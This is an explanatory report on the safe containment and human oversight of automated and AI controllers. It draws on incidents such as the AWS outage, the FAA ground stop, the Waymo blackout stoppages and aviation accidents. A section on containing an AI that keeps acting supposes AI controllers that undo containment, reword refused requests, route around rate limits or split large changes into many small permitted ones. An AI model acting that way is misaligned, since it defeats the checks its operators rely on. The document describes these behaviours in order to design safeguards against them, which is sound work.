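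An example with invented numbers shows why such a failure doesn't end by itself. A manager can process 100 lease requests a second, and each request expires after 60 seconds, so it can handle a burst of 6,000. If 20,000 machines request leases at once, the first 6,000 get them. The other 14,000 requests expire, and those machines send new ones. But the expired requests are still in the queue, and the manager spends 140 seconds on them before it reaches the new ones, which have also expired by then. Every minute, 14,000 more requests arrive and the manager can process only 6,000, so the queue keeps growing and no other machine ever gets a lease.

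In this state, repairing the original fault does not restore service. Someone also has to reduce the load or clear the queue. If engineers emptied the queue in the example and admitted 5,000 machines at a time, the manager would finish in under three minutes. AWS's engineers did much the same when they limited incoming work and restarted the computers running the management program. They didn't do this until almost two hours after DynamoDB came back, partly because AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this kind of collapse.

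The limits helped AWS recover, but they also meant that customers' requests for new servers kept failing after the leases were restored. Engineers began to relax the limits at 11:23 a.m. and took almost two and a half hours to remove them all. AWS has since promised to limit incoming work based on the length of the queue in a related system, and to test the lease system's recovery as well as its normal operation.

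### When protection adds to the disturbance

A backlog of network settings then caused a second problem. New virtual servers went into service before their settings arrived, so they failed automatic health checks and were removed. They returned when the next check succeeded. These repeated removals and returns overloaded the checking system and delayed its results. The delays triggered another safeguard, which took whole groups of machines out of service, including healthy ones. Some applications lacked enough capacity until engineers switched that safeguard off.

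If ten machines share a load that needs seven and a faulty check removes four, the other six are overloaded, respond slowly and begin to fail their checks too. A limit of three removals at a time would prevent this. If more than three machines seem to fail at once, the check may well be at fault. But when four machines really are broken, the limit leaves one of them receiving customers' requests. AWS is adding a limit of this kind to its load balancers.

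Facebook went offline for about six hours in October 2021 for a similar reason. A maintenance command accidentally disconnected its data centres from one another. Its DNS servers were set to withdraw from the internet if they lost contact with the data centres. That rule makes sense when one server has a bad connection, but this time all of them lost contact and withdrew. AI had no known part in that failure either.

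Relays at power plants have the same weakness, as the Iberian blackout showed, but a cap is harder to apply to them. Each relay protects its own equipment and has no information about how many others have tripped. If a relay stayed closed to support the grid, a large transformer might burn out, and replacing it can take more than a year. Grid planners therefore rely more on settings that let a plant stay connected through a brief disturbance without damage.

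### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The FAA's telecommunications network carries radar data and radio calls between remote sites and air traffic control centres. On 13 November 2026, a technician from L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, was installing a router at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of a move from copper lines to fibre. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* reports a preliminary account from Bryan Bedford, the FAA's head. An earlier attempt, on 21 October, had failed. This time the main fibre line had a fault that the technician didn't know about, and the router could not configure itself properly. He forced the installation through, and a flood of signals spread across the network from a backup copper line.

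A radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had replaced a router about three weeks earlier, also began to send excess data. The FAA counted about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which destabilised its older equipment. MeriTalk reports that the problem reached 17 of the FAA's 22 en route centres, which handle high-altitude traffic, and several facilities that guide aircraft near airports. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) reports that it affected both primary and backup lines at times.

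The instability began at 3:36 p.m. Eastern time, and the FAA stopped departures nationwide at 3:54, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did the FAA Issue a Nationwide Ground Stop on Friday*. Like a trading halt, a ground stop keeps new load off the system while engineers look for the fault. It works because an aircraft at a gate is already safe. The roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air still had to land. Controllers and pilots landed them using the radio frequencies and radar feeds that still worked, as Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* describes. Critical military, police and emergency flights continued. L3Harris blocked the two sites, the network stabilised, and departures resumed at 8:15 p.m.

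The FAA counted about 12,462 cancellations that day, 9,082 of them by major airlines. It says not all of these resulted directly from the ground stop, but gives no separate figure for those that did. Aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. Airlines cancelled more than 6,600 of the 41,000 flights scheduled for Saturday, according to Los Angeles Times' *What to know about flights after the U.S. nationwide ground stop* (2026). By Monday, only 73 of 25,586 flights were cancelled, according to Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop*.

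The cause is still in dispute. On 2 December the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, told senators that the router was sound but that L3Harris had configured and placed it so that messages circulated repeatedly. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that he asked his department's inspector general to investigate the company and audit the FAA's oversight of it. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the change to fibre. The owner of the router's manufacturer says the device worked as the installer had configured it (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). Bedford also said the failure exposed a flaw in the network's design. If messages did circulate in a loop, the flood could have continued without any new fault, and blocking the sites would have broken the loop.

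Sixty-eight devices of the same model were already running, according to WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* (2026), but the gradual installation had given no clear warning. The FAA has since disabled the broadcasting function on the others and paused further installations.

Three days before the failure, the FAA introduced an AI-supported planning system called SMART at all its en route centres. Officials and the developer say it played no part in the failure. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) explains that SMART sends recommendations to people and does not control flights.

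### Restarting from nothing

Most power stations need electricity for their pumps, fans and controls before they can produce any. Restarting a dead grid, known as a black start, therefore begins with a few stations that can start without outside power, such as hydroelectric plants with batteries or small diesel generators. Grid operators usually pay the owners to keep these stations ready. Each one energises a line to a larger station, which then starts. Operators reconnect customers a little at a time, because every addition lowers the grid's frequency.

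A common rule of thumb limits each addition of load to 5 per cent of the generation that is running, or 10 megawatts when 200 are running. A district that normally uses 6 megawatts may need 12 after hours without power, because all its refrigerators and heaters start together. Operators who planned from the normal figure could overload the island and have to start again.

The restored areas run as separate islands at first. Before operators join two islands, their voltages and frequencies must nearly match and their alternating-current waves must line up. Otherwise, a surge of current could damage generators or trip the connection.

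Computer systems must also be restarted carefully. In January 2023 the FAA reloaded a failing system that warns pilots of hazards. The restart took longer than expected, and the agency halted departures until shortly before 9 a.m., according to The Hill's *FAA says ‘damaged database file’ likely to blame for system outage*.

The people who restore a system need tools that work without it. AWS's engineers had to bring back internal tools before they could finish repairing DynamoDB, and Facebook's engineers lost many of theirs and had to go to the data centres. Backup equipment can also fail with the main system. In September 2025, two cut cables disabled both the primary and secondary data paths for air traffic control around Dallas. American Airlines' chief operating officer said the FAA had another way to release flights but that it was extremely slow, according to CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure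 is to blame for hours long ground stop*. A grid operator who plans to use an AI assistant during a black start has to make sure that the assistant's data centre and the link to it can run without the failed grid.

### Containing an AI that keeps acting

When a relay opens a breaker, the breaker normally stays open until a person or a fixed rule closes it. An AI controller, however, keeps taking new measurements and may treat the effects of containment as errors to correct. If relays disconnect 70 megawatts of customers, an AI whose objective is to supply everyone may try to reconnect them. Reconnecting them would lower the frequency, and the relays would disconnect them again. The AI needs a signal that containment is in force, but that may not be enough, so something outside the AI must also block commands that would undo the containment.

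| Method | What an AI might do during the failure | What the owner must change |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | Make the same mistake in every cell | Give no AI access to more than one cell, and update the cells at different times |
| Islanding | Send targets calculated for the whole grid | Block commands across the new border and use a controller prepared for the island |
| Load shedding | Reconnect customers too early | Lock the breakers until an operator or a fixed rule releases them |
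| Trading halts | Move its orders to another market, or queue them for the reopening | Halt linked markets together and cancel its waiting orders |
| Rate limits | Reword a refused request or try another tool | Count all its requests together, whichever route they take |
| Staged release | Make new, untested changes while engineers roll back the last one | Freeze its changes and record how to undo each one |
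| Limits on access | Cause a large change through many small, permitted ones | Limit the total for all copies of the AI together |

Rolling back an AI model restores the old software but doesn't undo what the new version did to the plant. If the new version drained a reservoir, the reservoir will still be empty after the rollback. Operators should introduce an agent's changes to a live system in stages, as they would a software release. Doing so might have limited the damage in the disputed Kiro incident at Amazon.

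Blocking an AI also has risks. If its last command stays in force, that command may remain suitable for an hour in a slow chemical process but for only a few seconds in a power grid. The block may also interrupt something useful, such as lowering the load on a line that is about to trip. If engineers can tell in advance which actions could spread the failure, the block should cover only those.

A measurement of the plant itself, such as a tank's level or the grid's frequency, is a better trigger for isolating an AI controller than a timer that acts when the controller stops sending commands. A faulty controller may keep sending commands in the correct format, so the timer may never act. A similar problem arose during the AWS outage, when the website where customers report problems switched to another region as planned but locked out legitimate users. The site was designed to bypass its account-checking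 system if that system failed to respond, but the system responded with invalid data.

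## Can a human notice a failure and take over in time?

Many of the safeguards described so far rely on a person as the last step. The operators at Yokkaichi can stop the AI, and the TwinGridShield gate sends a blocked command to a human or a certified controller. A human failsafe is a person expected to notice that the automation is failing and to override, replace or stop it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained more than 40 years ago why that person may be badly placed to help.

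Bainbridge (1983), writing mainly about process plants in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator spends long stretches watching a process that runs well and then has to handle the rare case the designers could not automate. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

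Watching the computer is hard because the owner usually installed it to make better or faster decisions than the operator. The operator can't check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. The staff at Yokkaichi had this difficulty when the AI moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Bainbridge concluded that if a person must check the details, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. Few people could follow a learned policy in this way.

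An operator who takes over also needs to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time and must act on very little information. Manual skill also fades with disuse, so the operator may be out of practice when a takeover is needed.

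### The time budget

A human failsafe works only if:

detection + diagnosis + decision + action + physical effect < time until harm

The last item on the left is easy to forget, but an operator may press the right button quickly and still be too late because a valve takes four minutes to close.

This comparison uses two cases. The first is a fast voltage disturbance like the one in Spain in April 2025, when 19 seconds passed between the first large loss of generation and the second. The second is a reservoir that is 90 centimetres below its rim and rising by half a centimetre a minute, so at that rate it would reach the rim in three hours. The times for the human steps are invented, and those for the control room are generous.

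| Step | Voltage disturbance | Filling reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 5 s | 60 min (staff read the level once an hour) |
| Diagnosis | 20 s | 20 min |
| Decision | 10 s | 10 min |
| Action | 5 s | 30 min (someone drives to the gate) |
| Physical effect | 1 s | 15 min |
| Total | 41 s | 135 min |
| Time until harm | 19 s | 180 min |

A better alarm would not give the control room enough time, because even with instant detection the other steps take 36 seconds. The reservoir's owner has 45 minutes to spare and can also use the sum to decide how often staff read the level. The steps after detection take 75 minutes, so staff must read it at least every 105 minutes.

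Bainbridge made the same distinction between fast and slow failures. If operators have several minutes to work out what is happening, they can shut the system down manually. If a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the process should not be built. For failures that develop at speeds in between, operators may be able to "buy time" with responses they have practised enough to perform without thinking. This requires frequent training on a realistic simulator and works only for the kinds of failure the trainers anticipated.

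One accident can have a slow phase and a fast one. In Spain, the operators had time to stop the oscillations that came before the blackout, but the steps they took had the side effect of raising the voltage.

Automation can also hide a failure, which leaves people less time to respond. Suppose a controller keeps the reservoir level steady by adjusting an outlet that can release up to 100 cubic metres a minute. Inflow and outflow are both 60 when an inlet valve begins to fail, and the inflow then grows by 1 cubic metre a minute every three minutes. The controller opens the outlet to match, so the level doesn't move for two hours. Then the outlet is fully open, and the level starts to rise and the controller can't stop it. An alarm on the level would give no warning in those two hours, but one set to sound when the outflow reaches 80 would sound after one hour. Bainbridge called this camouflage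 and recommended that automatic systems monitor for unusual movements, such as this rise in outflow.

### What watching does to attention

Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiments on keeping watch in the 1940s, because radar operators on British patrol aircraft were missing submarines. For two hours, his volunteers watched a hand move around a blank dial in small, regular steps and reported the rare occasions when it jumped twice as far. They missed about 15 per cent of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Bainbridge concluded from such studies that nobody can keep watch effectively for much more than half an hour when very little happens. But the volunteers still noticed roughly three jumps in four after the first half hour, and someone who performs at that level is useful as a second check, though not reliable enough to be the only one.

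She therefore wanted machines to monitor the system and alert people with sound. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down readings every hour does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Operators are also less likely to act on alarms if most of them are false. Suppose an AI controller fails once in 1,000 hours, and its alarm catches 99 per cent of failures but also goes off by mistake once in 100 hours. In 10,000 hours there will be about 10 real alarms and 100 false ones. An operator who assumed that every alarm was false would be right about 91 per cent of the time.

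*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman and two colleagues had volunteers steer and manage fuel by hand in a simple flight simulation while automation monitored the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about a third of the automation's failures when it was consistently reliable and about four in five when its reliability varied, because consistent good performance had taught them to stop looking. According to the 2010 review, experts become complacent too, and simple practice does not cure it.

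Even a person who notices the failure may be slow to act. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. Participants had anywhere from full control to none before the expert system failed. Those who understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions after the failure, and their understanding depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because people take in information passively when they are not using it to make decisions.

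In a later experiment, Endsley and David Kaber tested different ways of sharing a simulated control task between a person and a computer (*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, 1999). Performance improved when the computer carried out the actions and everything worked, but people who had not been carrying them out recovered less well when the automation failed. An owner who wants a person to be able to take over may therefore have to leave them some of the real work, and accept slower or less efficient operation when nothing is wrong.

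### Advice that people follow too readily

A person who has to approve each action may still become a passive watcher, because approving is easier than deciding. People tend to rely on a machine's advice instead of looking for evidence themselves, which is called automation bias. As a result, they miss problems that the machine doesn't flag, and they follow its advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong.

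In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people notice when an automated aid misses an event or gives a wrong instruction. Students flew a simple simulated aircraft, some with an aid that alerted them to events and some with only their gauges. When the aid failed to report an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. Many also followed a wrong instruction from the aid, even though the gauges contradicted it and they knew the gauges were accurate.

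An aid can still reduce the total number of missed events. If people respond to every alert and miss 41 per cent of the events the aid misses, an aid that overlooks 5 per cent of events leaves them missing:

0.05 × 0.41 ≈ 2 per cent

That is slightly better than the 3 per cent that unaided students missed. An aid that overlooked 10 per cent would leave them missing 4 per cent, and the aid stops helping once it overlooks more than about 7 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, because students in a laboratory have less at stake than a dispatcher. An owner could measure the same two rates with its own staff.

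Checking takes effort too. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made results worse because the operator worked out the decision anyway and then had to check the computer's. An approver with 30 seconds for each request may have to either repeat the computer's work or barely check it.

### How quickly drivers take over

Researchers have measured take-over times most often in cars. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) compiles 520 average times from 129 studies, almost all from driving simulators. Take-over time here runs from a warning or a dangerous event until the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. In one study, people braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average. In another, which gave a 60-second countdown, drivers took an average of 19.8 seconds.

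Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent and when they had no phone in their hands and nothing else to look at. They were also faster after a sound or vibration than after a purely visual warning or none. Age had no consistent effect. Drivers who had experienced a take-over earlier in the experiment were faster, which is a reason for caution about the results, because a real failure may be a driver's first and come without notice.

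People also take longer to respond when they have more time. An earlier review, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found that drivers with 3 seconds before a hazard took over after 1.14 seconds on average, while those with 7 seconds took 3.04. This does not show that 1.14 seconds is enough, because another review found that drivers with more time took over later but did it better. According to that review, less than 7 seconds was too little for a fully distracted driver. According to a third, 10 seconds seemed adequate.

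The average takeover time is the wrong figure for a safety limit. Zhang and colleagues found that the conditions with the longest average times also had the widest spread. Suppose drivers take 3 seconds on average with a standard deviation of 2, and the times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. A car that allowed only 3 seconds would give a large minority of drivers too little time. About one driver in 20 would need more than 6.8 seconds, and one in 100 more than 10.

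None of these times transfers directly to a control room. A driver can see the road and usually knows at once what a stationary truck means, and the brakes take effect immediately. A plant operator may need several minutes just to find out which of 200 alarms came first.

### One team for many machines

A person who can rescue one machine in time may be unable to rescue fifty at once. Remote operations centres rely on machines seldom needing help, which lets a small team look after a large fleet. This works as long as the machines need help at different times.

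Suppose a team can clear 40 requests a minute and a disturbance raises the number arriving to 60. The backlog grows by 20 a minute:

backlog after 30 minutes = (60 − 40) × 30 = 600 requests

wait for a new request = 600 ÷ 40 = 15 minutes

Each member of staff may be answering as quickly as before, but a failsafe that took seconds now takes a quarter of an hour. If the disturbance ends and requests drop to 30 a minute, the team reduces the backlog by only 10 a minute and needs another hour to clear it. Adding staff helps only if they are trained and available within that time. Owners can also sort requests by urgency so that a machine in a dangerous position doesn't wait behind 600 others, but somebody or something has to recognise which machine that is.

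Events that affect many machines at once matter more than the team's average workload. A team that is busy for only a tenth of an ordinary day can look overstaffed and still be overwhelmed when a blackout, a storm or a faulty update causes every machine to request help at the same time. In safety engineering terms, the team is a shared component, so an event that none of the machines can handle also disables their human failsafe.

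### The Waymo stoppages of 20 December 2025

Waymo runs taxis that an AI drives with no one at the wheel. When the AI cannot determine what to do, the car requests advice from a remote employee. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that the employee advises on the safest action but does not steer the car, which normally then proceeds.

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. AI had no known part in the blackout. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go and wait for an answer. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. Waymo reported no notable trouble at first. At about 5 p.m. the requests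 began to far exceed the usual number, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and sent cars to park or return to their depots.

The fleet recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the regulator's definition of a stop from which a car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or others had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals. It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stops rather than cars, and one car can stop several times. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

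*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One ambulance, dispatched at 5:14 p.m., encountered a disabled Waymo and arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire engine or similar vehicle on its way to a fire on Grant Avenue. Stationary Waymos delayed seven public transport vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, because stopping new trips did not move the cars that were already stuck.

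The emergency hotline failed much as the remote assistance did. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on it, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city had a second way to reach a human at Waymo, but the blackout overloaded both at the same time. The mayor eventually contacted the company himself.

### What overloaded the failsafe?

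Waymo attributes the delays to the surge in requests. Outside experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* also reports a loss of contact, along with the company's statement that the system was overwhelmed. Waymo's filing does not mention lost connections as a cause. Only Waymo has the records, so its explanation is better supported, but nobody independent has published a check of it.

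The law professor Smith speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays longer than the staff shortage alone would. He also noticed that stuck cars were blocking other Waymos. Staff might then have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software fault in the cars.

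Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that by early 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars. If each request took one minute (an invented figure), they could answer 70 a minute, enough for every car to ask once in 43 minutes. If 800 cars in one city each began to ask every five minutes, those cars alone would make 160 requests a minute, more than twice what the whole team could answer.

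Nobody outside the companies can replace the invented figures with real ones. When Senator Ed Markey questioned seven operators of driverless vehicles, none disclosed how often its remote staff intervene. His office also found that the delay in the connection between car and remote assistant varied among companies, and each apparently decides for itself how much delay is dangerous. All seven claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the office says a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo casts doubt on that.

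Waymo's main remedies reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so that they send fewer requests, and an internal alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. In the example, cars that sent a request every 20 minutes instead of every five would produce 40 requests a minute, which the team could handle. But more cars then cross dark intersections without human confirmation, in conditions where it might be most valuable. The company says it introduced the confirmations out of caution when its service was small. The safeguard took little effort with a handful of cars, but with hundreds it could lead to blocked streets.

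Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, says in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that regulators should require back-up remote operations for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman both favour extra permits for fleets above a certain size. More staff would provide spare capacity, but it is expensive to pay for capacity needed only a few times a year, and an earthquake could require more than a company is likely to pay for.

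Waiting for remote help would be far less dangerous if the car could always pull over before asking for it. Smith has argued that a vehicle should not count as highly automated if it pauses in a live traffic lane in a way a human driver would not. Unlike a parked car, a car waiting in an intersection only appears to be in a safe state. The problem also occurs outside blackouts. In November 2026, Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that cars had stopped in flooded streets in the same city, although nothing in the report suggests that the remote staff were overloaded.

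### Two failures and a rescue

Older accidents without AI show how a failsafe can break down at different points in the time budget. On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. According to the two governments' joint task force, a programming fault had stopped the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, at 2:14 p.m. The first of three important power lines failed at 3:05 after touching a tree. The loss that set off the uncontrollable cascade came at about 4:05.

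The operators had plenty of time to act, since disconnecting customers takes minutes. The task force thought that shedding 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout. But the operators did not know that their alarms were dead, and a control room whose alarms have failed looks like one where nothing is wrong. Neighbouring companies phoned to ask about problems that FirstEnergy's screens did not show. All the available time went on detecting the problem. A simple signal that stops when the alarm software stops would have helped, and Bainbridge had recommended "alarms on alarms" 20 years earlier.

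In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the pilots knew almost at once that something was wrong. The false sensor reading that made a program push the nose down also set off warnings about speed and stalling. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement and begin to correct it within about four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the outcome catastrophic. The US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, also criticised Boeing for testing pilots' responses without the other alarms that a failed sensor would trigger. The four-second estimate was therefore for a much easier problem than the one the crews faced.

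The second crew, on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, did find the right switch and turn off the electric system that was moving the tail. But the aircraft was flying so fast that the air pressed too hard on the tail for them to move it back by hand.

The crew of Qantas Flight 72 saved their aircraft. On 7 October 2008, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air-data units began to send false readings. The flight-control computers twice pushed the nose down sharply. The captain pulled back on his stick, recovered both times, and landed at the nearest suitable airport about 50 minutes after the first dive. Australia's transport safety investigators counted at least 110 injured among the 303 passengers. Twelve people on board were seriously injured, and nobody died.

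Several conditions favoured this crew. The aircraft was high enough to lose a few hundred feet safely. The computers' false commands lasted only a moment, so the captain soon regained control. The autopilot had disconnected about two minutes before the first dive, so he was already flying by hand and knew something was wrong. Even so, a human failsafe can limit the damage and still act too late to protect people who are not wearing seat belts. The captain could not prevent the first dive, which caused most of the injuries.

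*The ironies of human factors* (2025) warns against treating people's variable performance only as a weakness to be removed, since few of the usual safety measures would work without that variability. The Qantas crew received a stream of unreliable warnings that no checklist covered and had to decide which to ignore. A fixed rule might not have done as well. This is a good reason to keep people in such systems, although it does not make them faster.

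### Do duties of oversight protect anyone?

Lawmakers often respond to these risks by requiring a human to oversee the AI, as the EU does in Article 14 of its AI Act. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight that the policies expect. He also thinks the policies can do harm by making it seem acceptable to use a flawed system and by letting its developers and owners pass responsibility to the overseer. He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify the use and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. Green was writing about decisions such as bail and welfare, but the experiments on attention and automation bias give plant owners reason to take his argument seriously.

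In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. This can happen even if the operator had little control over the failure. An operator who gets 19 seconds for a 41-second task could easily end up in that position, because investigators would find that someone was on duty and had a stop button but did not press it.

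Sarah Sterz and colleagues replied to this kind of pessimism in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They accept that having a person present doesn't guarantee effective oversight, but argue that oversight can be effective under four conditions. The overseer needs enough power to change what the system does or its effects, enough access to information to understand the situation, enough self-control to act on their judgement, and intentions that fit the role. A tired or frightened person may lack the self-control, and an operator who keeps a dangerous process running to earn a production bonus would fail the condition on intentions.

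These conditions explain the cases fairly well. FirstEnergy's operators had the power to disconnect customers but lacked the information. The Ethiopian crew found the right switch but then lacked the power to move the tail. Waymo's assistants could help any one car but not several hundred at once. Sterz and colleagues do not put a number on any condition, but the time budget provides one for power, because a person has no useful power over a reservoir if their correction takes effect after it has overflowed.

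Green and Sterz disagree less than they seem to. Green objects to laws that assume human oversight works, while Sterz and her colleagues describe four conditions it must meet to work. The owner of a reservoir could show that all four hold if there are hourly readings, a gate that someone can reach, and staff who may close it without asking permission. In a voltage collapse that takes 19 seconds, no training or authority would make them hold, so the owner has to give the job to a relay or an automatic switch. People can still contribute by choosing the settings and keeping enough margin in the hours before anything goes wrong.

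## Can the AI be switched off and the system still be run?

A person who notices in time that an AI controller is failing may want to switch it off. Doing so is usually easier than finding something else to do the AI's work. "Switching it off" can mean three things, and a plant may allow one but not the others.

| Act | What it requires | Where it would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the whole system | A safe state, and a way to reach it without the AI | A power grid, which has almost no safe state |
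| Let a fallback controller take over | A tested controller with its own measurements that can cope with the plant's present condition | The two valves at Yokkaichi, which conventional automation never managed |
| Hand control to people | Enough trained staff on duty, manual controls that work, and time | A voltage collapse that takes 19 seconds |

A fallback controller also has to start from where the AI left off. If the AI is holding a valve 62 per cent open and the fallback's last setting was 40 per cent, the valve will jump when control transfers unless the fallback has been tracking the valve's position. If people take over, they need relief crews as well as skill, because a crew that can run a plant by hand for one shift can't do it for a week.

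### How the option disappears

Suppose a power line has a rating of 1,000 megawatts. An AI that follows the weather and the flows closely can run it safely at 95 per cent of that. Dispatchers working by hand react more slowly and need more room, so they can go only to 80 per cent. If the AI is switched off while the line carries 950 megawatts, the dispatchers must cut the load by:

(950 − 800) ÷ 950 ≈ 16 per cent

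On the day the owner installed the AI, they might have been able to switch it off without any loss. That option disappears as demand grows, in this case by 25 megawatts a year.

| Years since installation | Peak load | Load to disconnect if the AI is switched off at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 750 MW | None |
| 2 | 800 MW | None |
| 4 | 850 MW | 50 MW (6%) |
| 6 | 900 MW | 100 MW (11%) |
| 8 | 950 MW | 150 MW (16%) |

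Without the AI, the owner would have needed a second line after year 2. Postponing that expense may be the main reason for buying the AI, so each year the owner loses a little more of the option to switch it off, without ever deciding to. At night the load might drop to 600 megawatts, and the dispatchers could still switch the AI off then without disconnecting anyone.

Yokkaichi's reported saving of 40 per cent of its steam could have a similar effect. If the comparison was with manual operation, returning to manual control would take about 1.7 times as much steam as the AI uses (1 ÷ 0.6). The plant can do this as long as it has the boilers to supply the extra steam. If the owner gave up that spare capacity, the operators could be unable to run the column by hand even if they knew how.

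The staff and equipment needed for manual operation can also be lost. An owner who needs four dispatchers to run the system manually but only two alongside an AI can save money by cutting the other two. A panel of switches may seem unnecessary once a screen does the same job, even if the screen works only through the AI's software. The remaining staff also get less practice at running the system manually.

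### What pilots forget

Airlines have worried for decades about pilots losing practice at flying by hand. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation. Only two said they ever practised with all the automatic aids off, yet most could still read the instruments and steer accurately enough.

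The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles. None of the 16 still practised navigating by radio beacons alone. When they had to, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet, and those misses averaged 4,686 feet. They also had difficulty recognising failed instruments after the researchers secretly disabled the automatic warnings. Performance on these tasks was related to how often a pilot's mind wandered from the flight while the automation was on. The pilots were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time with full automation, against 7 per cent when they flew by hand without aids.

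Steering skill may be less durable than these results suggest. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly chosen airline pilots on a manual landing approach. Long-haul crews, who make only a few flights a month, flew it less accurately, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. Casner and colleagues tested fewer pilots and counted only large deviations, so they could easily have missed a gradual decline.

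If the pattern holds in control rooms, an operator who has worked with an AI for five years will probably remember how to move a valve but may be slow to work out which one to move.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when its airspeed readings failed. Ice crystals had probably blocked the three probes that measure speed, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012). The autopilot, which was conventional automation and not AI, disconnected, and two copilots had to fly the plane while the captain was resting.

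The copilots noticed that they had lost the airspeed readings, but neither called for the procedure for this. Less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected, they had taken the aircraft outside the conditions in which it can fly, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, which summarises the French investigation. The captain had not yet returned to the cockpit. All 228 people on board died. FlightGlobal reports that the investigators attributed the excessive control movements to shock at the disconnection, made worse by a lack of training in high-altitude handling.

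Neither copilot in this accident had trained to fly by hand at high altitude. The accident is therefore better evidence of a skill that nobody had taught than of skills lost to automation, which is how people often cite it. The autopilot did that work on ordinary flights, and the lack of training became critical when the crew had to take over a task they had hardly ever performed.

### Doctors after AI assistance

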